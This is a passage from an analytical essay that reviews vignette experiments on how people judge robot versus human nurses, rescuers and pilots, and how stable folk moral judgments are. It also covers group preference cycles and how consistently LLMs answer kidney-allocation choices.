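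## Whether people want the same conduct from a robot as from a human

People who object to a robot's moral decision may think the decision was wrong, or they may dislike that a robot made it. A designer who wants to follow folk moral judgment needs to know which. If people want a robot nurse to do what a good human nurse would do, the designer can learn most of what the robot needs from the norms on the ward. If they want something else from robots, somebody has to find out what it is by some means other than watching nurses.

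Psychologists usually study this question with vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and judge what a character did. The versions of the story differ mainly in whether the character is a human or a robot. On the evidence so far, people mostly want the same conduct from both, but in several experiments they judged a robot more harshly than a human for doing the wrong thing.

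### What care-home residents feared

Laakasuo and colleagues first studied people who might soon meet a nursing robot. Between October 2017 and June 2018, an anthropologist interviewed 30 people aged 69 to 97 who lived in nine care homes in southern Finland. The anthropologist read them the version of the refused-medicine story in which the robot uses force, asked what they thought, and then asked how they would feel if the nurse were human.

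Most residents reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many focused so much on this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most daily activities on their own felt most threatened, while a few who needed the most care supposed they would get used to anything. A care home should therefore be careful about treating a lack of complaints as approval, because the residents who object least may be those who have lost the most independence.

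The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because a person would know what they were doing and do it anyway. Many others said they could at least ask a human for reasons or hope for some empathy. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. A 91-year-old woman worried that, with a robot, she wouldn't know whether the doctor had ordered the medicine.

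When the residents imagined a robot forcing medication on a patient, two-thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. When they imagined a human nurse doing it, about half held the nurse responsible, though they still saw the doctor as highly responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible, but they were adamant that it was not the robot. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person to account. Most of these residents saw no such gap, since they could name someone responsible. But the people they named were not at the bedside, so a patient could not ask them there for an explanation.

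These interviews cannot show how much difference the robot made, because every resident heard about the robot first and nobody heard the version in which it respects the refusal.

### Four experiments on forced medication

In the first experiment, which the paper calls Study 2, 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo each read one of four versions of the story. The nurse was either a human or a robot, and either forced the medicine on the patient or defied the doctor by respecting the patient's refusal. Readers then rated ten statements, such as that the nurse's actions were morally right, necessary or inhumane, and the researchers combined the ratings into an approval score from 1 to 7. When the nurse used force, the robot scored 0.97 lower than the human. When the nurse respected the refusal, there was no reliable difference.

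Three more experiments each added a detail that might explain the gap. Study 3 described the nurse as either highly competent or constantly making mistakes. In Study 4, the patient was either unchanged the next day or dead from a sudden illness. In Study 5, the chief physician who gave the order was either a human or an AI.

| Study | Participants | Added detail | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
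|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135, in a library | None | 0.97 |
| 3 | 981, online | Competent nurse | 0.58 |
| | | Incompetent nurse | 0.68 |
| 4 | 267, in a library | Patient lives | 0.56 |
| | | Patient dies | 0.70 |
| 5 | 500, online | Human or AI doctor | About 0.72 on average |

The last figure is half the published value of 1.44, which appears to be the sum of the gaps under the two doctors. These four samples total 1,883 people, but the paper's abstract gives 2,150. The difference of 267 is exactly the size of Study 4, so the researchers may have counted that study twice. A further experiment in the appendix had 403 participants, so including it would not explain the difference.

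The gap persisted in every variation, so readers did not rate the robot lower simply because they assumed it was bad at its job or expected its decision to end badly. The gap also remained when an AI gave the orders, although readers then approved more of refusing to use force. They approved most when a robot nurse defied an AI doctor.

In Study 3, readers also wanted different conduct from a human and a robot when the nurse was incompetent. They preferred a competent human nurse to respect the refusal, but they preferred an incompetent one to obey the doctor, by 0.35 points. This is reasonable, since a nurse who keeps making mistakes may also be wrong about whether the patient needs the drug. The same reasoning should apply to a faulty robot, but readers did not reverse their preference when the robot was incompetent. The appendix experiment found a similar pattern when the nurse was described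 as disliked. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that an agent's character affects judgments of humans but not of robots. That conclusion is too broad for competence, because readers in Study 3 generally rated incompetent robots lower too.

The wording of the stories may have contributed to the gap. The human nurse "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that one course is better, and forcing a pill on somebody may seem colder when it follows from a calculation. If so, the word would make only the harmful act look worse, because the robot also calculates when it respects the refusal, and people did not judge it more harshly for that.

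The researchers acknowledge a further ambiguity. The nurse who respects the patient always disobeys the doctor, so the ratings could reflect either high regard for the patient's autonomy or tolerance for robots that question orders. A designer would want to know which, because a robot that respects refusals is much easier to manage than one that disobeys doctors in general.

### A milder story in which the gap disappeared

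Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story for 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. In this version, the nurse visits a woman at home. The woman is physically ill but has no cognitive problems, and she refuses a drug because it is unpleasant. The nurse explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then either respects her decision or tells her that she will have to take it, but does not use force.

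Readers again preferred the nurse who respected the refusal, with an average moral acceptance rating of 5.16 out of 7, against 4.54 for the nurse who overrode it. But this time, whether the nurse was a human or a robot made no reliable difference, and both scored about 4.5 for overriding the patient. A half-point gap would probably have shown up in samples of this size, so the difference from the earlier experiments is more likely due to the story than to chance.

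Several changes in the story could be responsible. Insisting is milder than forcing, nobody has ordered the nurse to overrule the patient, and the robot gives a reason before it announces its decision. In the story, an AI system also programs the medical instructions even when the nurse is human, which makes the two nurses more alike. Laakasuo and colleagues cite some independent evidence that the kind of pressure matters. Vanderelst and Willems (2020) found that people generally object when a care robot violates a patient's autonomy, but how strongly they object depends on whether the robot repeats a request or gives the drug by force, and on how ill the patient is.

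None of these stories describes the drug as vital, and Soares and colleagues do not specify the illness. People who want a robot to accept a patient's refusal of a useful drug might feel differently about a vital one such as insulin.

Soares and colleagues also asked readers to rate the nurse, whether human or robot, on warmth, competence and trustworthiness. Readers rated the nurse who respected the refusal much warmer than the one who overrode it (4.88 against 3.39), but slightly less competent (4.83 against 5.14) and slightly less trustworthy (5.11 against 5.37). The difference in trust appeared only when the nurse had talked about the benefits of the drug (5.01 for the respectful nurse against 5.54 for the overriding one). When the nurse had talked about the harm of refusing, readers trusted both equally.

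"Trustworthy" here combines ratings of the nurse as reliable, sincere and honest. A nurse who recommends a drug and then insists on it is acting consistently with her own advice, so readers could trust her and still think she was wrong. A hospital that chose its robot's conduct by measuring trust could therefore end up with a robot that explains the benefits of a drug and then overrules the patient, although people find that conduct less acceptable.

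Readers also held the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 versus 3.30), whichever decision the nurse made. So people can find the same act equally acceptable from a human and a robot and still hold the robot less responsible. Like the Finnish residents, they seem to judge whether the patient was treated properly separately from who should take the blame.

### Rescues, trolleys and missile strikes

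People might expect a robot to follow other norms besides respecting a refusal. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, by Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, uses a story about a lifeguard who sees two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into cold water and drift apart, and the lifeguard has time to save either the drunk pair or the innocent fisherman. Both options are rescues, so readers cannot favour one simply because they dislike killing or prefer to do nothing.

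In the first experiment, with 216 participants, readers approved of the robot 1.01 points more when it saved the fisherman. For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31, too small to distinguish from chance. Later experiments sometimes made the fisherman the drunk one, to separate innocence from the number of lives. Among 912 online participants, the least acceptable decision was for an android to save one drunk fisherman and leave two innocent people to drown. Readers found this 0.69 points less acceptable than the same decision by a human. A Czech replication with 811 participants found a gap of 0.76.

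When both parties were equally innocent or equally at fault, numbers mattered more. The 915 participants in that experiment preferred the lifeguard to save two people rather than one. They rated an android 0.49 points lower than a human for saving the one, but not reliably lower for saving the two.

The seven experiments had 3,752 participants in all. In the six where one party was guilty and the other innocent, with 2,837 participants, readers approved less of saving the guilty party when a robot did it than when a human did, by 0.29 standard deviations. For saving the innocent party, the difference was 0.06, which could easily be chance. An effect of 0.29 is fairly small. Assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings, a random reader of the robot story would be harsher than a random reader of the human story about 58 per cent of the time. In one experiment, with 446 participants, the choice was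 between saving one drunk boater and one innocent fisherman, and approval did not differ reliably between human and robot. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that people may judge different agents more alike when the right choice seems obvious.

The Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio also put the robot version on its website, where about 19,000 people answered. They rated saving the fisherman 6.32 out of 7 and saving the drunk pair 2.94. When an engine fault had caused the crash, the ratings were 4.93 for the fisherman and 5.10 for the pair. This is good evidence that these self-selected respondents wanted a rescue robot to take blame into account. Whether they were stricter with robots than with humans is unknown, because the survey had no version with a human lifeguard. The preference would also be hard to act on, since the robot would have to decide in seconds who had caused an accident.

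Trolley problems give a different result. In these stories, somebody can either kill one person to save several others or do nothing and let the others die. Sundvall and colleagues report that Malle and colleagues (2015) found that readers blamed a human more for killing the one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot equally for both. When asked which decision was morally wrong, readers judged the human more harshly for acting and the robot more harshly for doing nothing. Komatsu and colleagues (2021) likewise found that people in Japan and the United States judged a robot more negatively than a human for doing nothing.

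This result could reflect a preference for robots that act rather than for utilitarian robots. People can easily understand why a human would freeze, but they may question why anyone gave the job to a robot that does nothing. The rescue experiments support this reading. Inaction was not an option in them, and the preference for saving more lives was not reliably stronger for robots than for humans.

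In a 2019 study by Malle and his colleagues, people read about a human pilot or an AI that was ordered to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders, and that either obeyed or refused. They blamed the human more for refusing than for obeying. They blamed the AI equally for either choice, and blamed it less than the human for refusing. Laakasuo and colleagues add that this difference shrank when both agents were free to act without their superiors' orders.

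Whether a robot should make moral decisions is a separate question from whether its decision was right. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, including medical ones, and that a good outcome does not remove the aversion. Laakasuo and colleagues compare this with a child who has to make a grave decision. We may think the child should never have had to make it and still judge the child leniently. Similarly, someone could agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that robots should not make moral decisions and still approve of a robot that respected a patient's refusal.

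### Whether a robot's face matters

A robot that looks almost human can make people uneasy, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) tested whether this unease affects moral judgment in *Moral Uncanny Valley*. In their first experiment, 150 library visitors read three trolley-type dilemmas beside a picture of the decision-maker. The picture showed a man, Honda's robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or Sonny's face blended with a human one. Readers found the same decisions less moral when they came from Sonny or the blended face than when they came from the man or Asimo. The evidence is modest, because the comparison of those two pairs was statistically significant but a general test for differences among the four pictures was not.

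Other studies suggest the opposite. In 2016, Malle and his colleagues found that readers judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human, and judged only a mechanical-looking robot differently. Soares and colleagues asked people who had read about the robot nurse to choose the picture closest to what they had imagined. Those who imagined a more human-like robot found its conduct slightly more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.14. But approving of the nurse may have led people to picture her as more human. The researchers also asked all participants which of six robots would suit nursing best, and 57 per cent chose the most human-like.

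People's beliefs about a robot's mind can also change how they judge it. Sundvall and colleagues described an android that could think for itself and a floating drone that only followed its program. Readers judged the android, but not the drone, more harshly than a human for saving the drunk pair. When the researchers swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think for itself and the android only followed its program, readers judged both robots more harshly than a human. So a human-like body and a human-like mind may each make people judge a robot more harshly, at least when it makes the less popular choice.

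These findings are too mixed to support a general rule about how human a care robot should look. The uncanny-valley experiment used pictures from a set chosen because it reliably makes people uneasy, and a manufacturer would presumably avoid such faces. A care home would learn more by showing residents the robot it plans to buy.

### Why people might judge robots differently

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to machines partly to a belief that they lack a mind and cannot think or feel as people do. This fits the residents who called the robot cold. But lacking a mind should count against a robot whatever it decides, and participants in Laakasuo and colleagues' experiments judged the robot more harshly than a human only when it used force. Some residents thought that having a mind made a human nurse's violence worse. Giving machines more of a mind may not help, since Bigman and Gray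 found that people were less willing to let a medical computer make decisions if it seemed to have a mind.

Malle and his colleagues attribute the missile results to the agent's role. A soldier belongs to a chain of command, so an order partly justifies obeying it, and refusing is itself a violation. People may see a machine as less bound by that chain, so they give it less credit for obeying and blame it less for refusing. The same could be true on a ward, where a doctor's order might partly excuse a human nurse who uses force. This would also explain why the gap disappeared in Soares and colleagues' story, where nobody orders the nurse to overrule the patient.

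Other results fit this explanation less well. In Study 5, the gap between the human nurse and the robot did not narrow when the order came from an AI instead of a doctor, though an AI's order should presumably excuse the human less. The lifeguard in the rescue stories has no orders, yet readers were still harsher on the robot when it made the worse choice.

Another explanation is that robots belong to an unfamiliar category. Laakasuo and colleagues argue in the uncanny-valley paper that humans evolved ways of thinking about tools, animals and one another, but had no experience of objects that make decisions. A robot that seems to fall between these categories is hard to judge, and the discomfort may lower people's opinion of what it does. This could explain the lower opinion of robots with near-human faces, but it does not easily explain why the discomfort should vanish when the robot leaves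 the patient alone.

The residents' remarks suggest that people may also be giving humans the benefit of the doubt. A reader can imagine that the human nurse checked with the doctor, hated using force or knew something the story leaves out, but it is harder to imagine this about a robot. When the conduct is good, nobody needs an excuse, so people judge the human and the robot about equally. This would explain the forced-medication results and most of the rescue results.

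If that is right, a robot could reduce the penalty by giving its reasons. Soares and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their robot explained itself and readers judged it no more harshly than the human. But every nurse in their story gave a reason, so there was no silent nurse for comparison. The reason that raised trust also did so when the nurse overruled the patient, so a robot that is good at giving reasons could win trust for conduct that people think is wrong.

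### From stories to wards

Stories let researchers change the nurse from a human to a robot and keep almost everything else the same, which would be very hard on a real ward. Soares and colleagues asked participants whether their story was realistic, and 84 per cent said it was. But readers of these stories have information that a witness would lack. Laakasuo and colleagues' readers know that the drug is not indispensable and that the doctor insisted, while a relative looking through the door would see only a robot holding somebody's arm.

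Most participants also judged as onlookers. A patient who has to accept the next dose from the same robot may care less about whether its decision was morally acceptable than about whether it will make the same decision again. The care-home residents were closer to the patient's position, but there were only 30 of them, and they too were responding to a story.

In the forced-medication experiments, each reader saw only one version. The ratings therefore show a difference between two groups, but not whether anyone would defend a stricter standard for robots if asked directly. Laakasuo and colleagues accept that people's explicit choices might differ from these ratings. A nurse who saw both stories side by side might decide that force was equally wrong in each, or that a robot should never use force while a human sometimes may. These answers would lead to different rules, and a designer cannot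 tell from the existing ratings which one people would give.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers collected the data before late 2022, when ChatGPT began to make conversation with machines an ordinary experience. If unfamiliarity causes part of the gap, the gap may already be smaller. If people judge robots harshly because they cannot ask a robot for its reasons, they may judge one that answers questions fluently differently from the silent one in the story.

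One large experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would use the same verbs for the human and the robot nurse, and independently vary whether the nurse uses force or only insists, whether a doctor has ordered it, and whether the nurse gives a reason. That makes 16 versions. At 150 readers each, the experiment would need 2,400 people, fewer than took part in the rescue experiments. If roles explain the gap, it should appear mainly when there is an order. If the benefit of the doubt explains the gap, a good reason should shrink it. Afterwards, readers could see the matching story about the other nurse and say whether the same rule should apply to both.

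A live study would have to be gentler, because no ethics committee would let a robot force medicine on volunteers. The robot could instead press people to do something harmless that they had declined, such as another set of exercises, and a human carer could use the same words with a different group. Researchers could record who gave in, who complained, and who was willing to work with the same robot or carer the next day. Today's care robots mostly talk, so this would test a kind of pressure they can already apply.

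## Whether folk moral judgment is consistent enough to encode

Even if people want the same conduct from a robot nurse as from a human one, a designer still has to find out what that conduct is, and people do not always give the same answer. One person may judge the case of the refused medicine differently on different days, or when a researcher rewords it. A patient, a nurse and a relative may each be consistent and still disagree with one another. Each kind of inconsistency needs its own remedy, because a method that reduces one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

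### One person on different days

Boerstler and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between two kidney patients at a time, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions and included the same six pairs, with the patients and their features reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the responses of the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

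The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated question. In the larger study, stability was at least 99 per cent for three pairs in which almost everyone favoured the same patient, and between 86 and 88 per cent for three controversial pairs. Across both studies, participants changed their answers to individual controversial pairs 10 to 14 per cent of the time, within the 10 to 18 per cent range given in the paper's abstract.

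At 86 per cent stability, a single answer matches the person's usual one 86 per cent of the time. The other 14 per cent matters more for a robot than for a survey, because a robot could apply the unusual answer to every patient on every round. Asking three times helps. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least two of the three match the usual one is

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.95

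Taking the majority of five answers would raise the match with a person's usual answer to about 98 per cent. But individuals' stability ranged from 50 to 100 per cent on the controversial pairs. For somebody at 60 per cent, the majority of three answers matches the usual one only 65 per cent of the time, and somebody at 50 per cent has no usual answer. The measure also overstates stability a little. A person who tossed a coin at all 20 showings of a pair would on average appear 59 per cent stable, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

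Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. When asked to confirm each choice, people in the larger study changed it less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair of patients, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 when they gave their usual answer. Their choices varied most when a model fitted to those choices gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose differently on different days without changing their mind.

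In a less reassuring analysis, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. Some of this disagreement comes from the modelling, since even an artificial chooser that followed a fixed rule reached only 89 per cent. Still, people's agreement with themselves was surprisingly close to their agreement with strangers.

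Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. Some also changed how they decided. The more stable participants tended to rely more heavily on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they thought or getting tired. A designer should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

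To learn where somebody draws the line, a program also has to ask about close cases, where answers are least stable. In earlier simulations, Keswani and colleagues tested two methods that pick each new question to be as informative as possible. The better one handled small amounts of noise. When the simulated person's preferences changed drastically and the cases had many features, neither method did better than asking questions at random, and sometimes they did worse.

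People reverse explicit moral verdicts too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked them again about a week later. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint, moving by an average of 3.6 points. This figure compares two answers with each other, unlike Boerstler and colleagues' measure, on which someone with 86 per cent stability would give two different answers about 24 per cent of the time.

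When 241 participants came back for a third round, those who had reversed a verdict before were more likely to do so again, although verdicts reversed for good reasons should have lasted. Only about 19 per cent of the first round of reversals came from people who said that thinking about the scenarios or discussing them had changed their mind. The difficulty of the dilemmas probably doesn't fully explain the reversals, because Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

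### One case in different words

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order of two stories affects how people judge them, and whether training in philosophy protects against this. In one pair, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless somebody either diverts it towards one person or pushes one person in front of it. People who read about pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. Order had similar effects for pairs about omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person or failing to offer one's own, and for pairs about outcome, such as a drunk driver who kills somebody or gets home without hurting anyone. Order influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other people, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

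People distinguish between an act and an omission, or between one outcome and another, more often after reading the stories in one order than in the other. This is inconsistent because hardly anyone would say that the order was morally relevant, though drawing the distinction is not inconsistent in itself.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested expertise under more favorable conditions. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to judge similar cases. They told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

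Participants also had to choose how to respond to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800, so both would save 200 on average. In experiments like this, people tend to prefer the certain option when the wording mentions lives saved, and the gamble when it mentions deaths. The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. Neither the delay, nor familiarity with the problems, nor self-reported expertise reduced the effects. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found a related bias in philosophers, who judged an act differently depending on whether the story was about them or somebody else. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, notes that later work has confirmed the order effects.

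A common reply is that most judgments do not shift when the wording changes. This may well be true, but most experiments cannot show it, because they give each wording to a different group. Suppose 60 per cent of one group approve of leaving the patient alone, and 40 per cent of another group approve when the story is worded differently. The 20-point gap could mean that a fifth of people would change their answer, or that everybody would, with 60 per cent switching from approval to disapproval and 40 per cent the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave different versions to the same people. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments, points out that how worrying this is depends on how many judgments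 are unreliable.

Repeating the question does not remove a framing effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person favours leaving the patient alone 70 per cent of the time when the story says the patient "declines the medicine", but only 40 per cent of the time when it says the patient "goes without treatment". If a designer uses only one wording and takes the majority of several independent answers, the result will usually favour leaving the patient alone with the first wording, but usually not with the second.

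| Number of answers | Chance of a majority for leaving: "declines the medicine" | Chance of a majority for leaving: "goes without treatment" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 43 points |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 83 points |

Collecting more answers makes the designer surer of the result under each wording, and therefore surer that the two results differ. Using both wordings equally often would give an average of 55 per cent in favour of leaving, but a different mix would give a different average. It is better to show the person both versions side by side and ask whether the difference should matter.

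In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people and found that the way a question is asked can reverse which of two acts people judge more moral. A hospital might therefore get one ranking if it asked staff to rate each option separately and a different ranking if it asked the same staff to choose between the options.

### Stable rules that look inconsistent

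Some moral judgments appear inconsistent because the model used to describe them is too simple. In their interviews about kidney decisions, Keswani and colleagues heard several rules that a weighted sum of features would miss. Some people counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger of staying on dialysis became serious. Others considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Two people said child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

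People could also give weight to the same feature for different reasons. Some held heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient would not look after the new kidney, while others thought the patient bore some responsibility for the illness. If the patient had since recovered from addiction, the first group might drop the objection and the second might keep it. A model that learned only how much weight people gave to drinking could not predict that difference.

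Several people decided by one feature and considered another only if the patients were close on the first. Suppose someone choosing between two hypothetical patients gives the kidney to the one who would gain more years of life, unless the difference is five years or less, in which case the one who has waited longer gets it.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 |
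| B | 16 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 5 |

Suppose a person is choosing which patient should get a kidney. A and B would gain a similar number of years, so the person picks B, who has waited longer. The person picks C over B for the same reason, but picks A over C because A would gain eight more years. The person would give the same answers every day, yet no set of scores can reproduce them, because B would need a higher score than A, C a higher score than B, and A a higher score than C. Fitting a model that gives every patient a score would mean treating at least one of these choices as a mistake.

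After seeing all three choices together, the person might agree that it was a mistake. Or they might defend the rule by arguing that forecasts of life expectancy are too rough for a difference of four years to mean much. Either way, the designer would learn more by asking about the rule than by repeating the question.

Some people had no settled rule to discover. When Keswani and colleagues asked people how they decided, most preferred giving each feature a weight, but none could say exactly what the weights were. One participant had said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. This change was probably an improvement, because the participant had a reason for it, but in a record of choices it would look the same as wavering.

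### Three consistent people and no winner

People with clear and stable views can still be inconsistent as a group. Suppose a patient refuses medicine, and a robot can leave, remind the patient again, or call the doctor. The patient wants the robot to leave, but would rather hear another reminder than have it call the doctor. The nurse thinks a reminder usually works, but would rather the robot called the doctor than left. The family wants the robot to call the doctor, but would rather it left than kept pestering the patient. A majority therefore prefers leaving to reminding, reminding to calling, and calling to leaving, which gives the robot no consistent ranking to follow.

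| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Leave | Remind | Call |
| Nurse | Remind | Call | Leave |
| Family | Call | Leave | Remind |

The patient and the family prefer leaving to reminding. The patient and the nurse prefer reminding to calling. The nurse and the family prefer calling to leaving. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

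If the robot compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, it will always choose the third. If it starts with leaving and reminding, leaving wins but then loses to calling. If it starts with reminding and calling, reminding wins but then loses to leaving. A programmer who wrote the comparisons in an arbitrary order would therefore determine what the robot does without realising it.

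The Kemeny rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes between pairs of options. Here three rankings tie, each with a different option at the top. With more voters and unequal majorities, the rule would often produce a single best ranking, though computing it can become impractical when there are many options.

Cycles may be uncommon in practice. If three people each ranked three options at random, a cycle would arise in 12 of 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent. The cycle here would not occur if everyone ranked the options by how close each came to the amount of interference they thought ideal, with leaving at one end, calling at the other and reminding in between. The family breaks this pattern by preferring both extremes to the middle.

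A more basic problem is that giving each person one vote may be wrong. The patient has to take the drug or live with the consequences of refusing it, and a competent patient has a claim, based on autonomy, that the nurse and the family do not have. If the patient's choice determines whether the robot may keep asking, and a hospital rule determines when it must report a refusal, there is less left to vote on. But giving the patient or the hospital that authority is a moral decision, and it has to be made before any votes are counted.

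### The certainty of LLMs

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by asking an LLM the same question many times. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave a group of LLMs 14 kidney choices from an earlier study of people, repeating the set 60 times for each model. People had chosen against the majority 17.3 per cent of the time, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent for the models. When given the option of tossing a coin, people took it fairly often, but the models rarely did.

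The comparison is a little unfair, because a group of people includes those who disagree with one another, while repeated answers from one model are more like one person answering many times. Boerstler and colleagues found that a single person is also very consistent on easy cases. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital might use one model for all its decisions, so the model's answers should reflect the range of views among the people it serves. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

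The models' consistency did not bring their answers closer to people's. On several controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' work, most models repeatedly favoured the patient most people had not chosen. So if consistency were enough to make a standard fit to encode, a designer would have to prefer an LLM's judgments to the public's even where they conflicted.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting new choices from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree. The models also learned to express indecision, but more than 60 per cent of their undecided answers came where the person had made a choice. They also failed to express indecision in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had been undecided. A ward robot trained this way might hesitate over a routine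 dose but act confidently when staff disagree about how to handle a patient's refusal.

### From inconsistency to unfitness

Together, these findings suggest an argument against using folk moral judgment as a standard for robots:

1. Designers who encode folk moral judgment have to learn it from people's answers.
2. Those answers vary with the day and the wording, and people disagree with one another.
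3. When two answers conflict and nothing morally relevant has changed, at least one of them is wrong.
4. The answers do not show which one is wrong.
5. A robot should not follow a standard that contains errors its designers cannot find.
6. Designers should therefore not encode folk moral judgment.

People's answers vary in hard cases but seldom in easy ones. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. If folk judgment about hitting a patient is equally stable, a designer can encode the prohibition with confidence. Variation in hard cases therefore doesn't rule out using folk moral judgment as a whole.

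In hard cases, some variation shows error. A person who says that somebody should sacrifice one life to save five, and a week later says that they should not, must be wrong one of those times. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14 of every 100 pairs of ratings were reversals, so at least 14 of every 200 ratings, or 7 per cent, were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because people who give the same answer twice can be wrong both times.

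Other variation comes from context. A nurse might leave one patient alone and call the doctor about another because the second patient seemed confused. If the designer's description leaves out the confusion, the nurse will look inconsistent. Missing context probably explains little of the change in the repeated experiments, where the written facts stayed the same, although people can fill the gaps in a short story differently each time. It could explain much more of the variation on a real ward.

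People may also change their answers in close cases because they see the options as tied. If reminding a patient once more and coming back after lunch are equally acceptable, someone who recommends each on different days has made no mistake. The kidney experiments forced people to choose one patient, so a tie would look like instability. People's longer response times and the near-equal priorities fit this explanation. It fits the philosophers' order effects less well, because someone who merely saw a tie would have no reason to favour different answers after different orders.

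When a person gives conflicting answers, it is sometimes possible to tell which one is wrong. If the variation is random, repeating the question can identify the person's usual answer. If the wording causes the conflict, the person can look at both versions and decide which answer they accept. Neither method shows that the final answer is morally correct, but each can remove a mistake that the person would admit. According to Dabbagh, Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue that moral intuitions cannot justify our beliefs without further support. This argument is compatible with Sinnott-Armstrong's proposal to correct people's judgments before using them in AI, but it counts against a robot that copies people's first answers.

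If we required a standard without undetectable errors, we would have to reject the alternatives to folk judgment too. Philosophers' judgments also shift with order and wording, so a robot that followed ethicists could inherit the same errors. Hospitals already let nurses act on judgments that are presumably no more stable than other people's. But a robot programmed with one bad answer repeats it every time, whereas nurses who sometimes misjudge a close case make their mistakes with different patients on different days, and a colleague may notice.

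A more defensible conclusion is that a robot should act on folk moral judgment when people give the same answer on different days and to different wordings of the question, and should otherwise hand the decision to a person. This resembles the Andersons' rule for cases on which ethicists disagree. When a patient refuses medicine, the ward would also need a fixed rule on reporting, because people disagree about whether the robot should call somebody at all.

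It is not yet clear whether people's judgments about the refused medicine are stable, because the experiments on forced medication asked each reader only once. To find out, researchers could ask nurses, patients and members of the public about the case every two weeks for two months, using two wordings and varying facts that might matter, such as whether the patient seems confused. People could choose "leave", "remind" or "call", or say that more than one option was acceptable. At the end, the researchers would show each person any conflicting answers they had given, ask for an explanation, and repeat the questions a month later.

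If the conflicts were errors, most people should pick one answer and still give it a month later. If context explained them, people should be able to name the fact that changed their answer, and that fact should predict their answers to new cases. If the case allowed reasonable doubt, many people should say that either answer was acceptable, and the ward could choose between them based on something like cost. But if people firmly chose one answer and then reversed it again, designers would have no settled judgment to encode for that case and would need another basis for the robot's instructions.

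## Whether current systems can learn and apply local norms

Even when everyone on a ward agrees on a norm, a robot still has to learn it. Suppose that when a patient refuses a pill, the nurses wait until after the next meal, then send whoever the patient likes best to ask again. No manual contains this rule, but a new nurse would probably pick it up within a week or two. Tests published in 2026 suggest that a large language model would usually follow such a rule if told it, but would often fail to work it out on its own.

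### How a norm reaches a robot's actions

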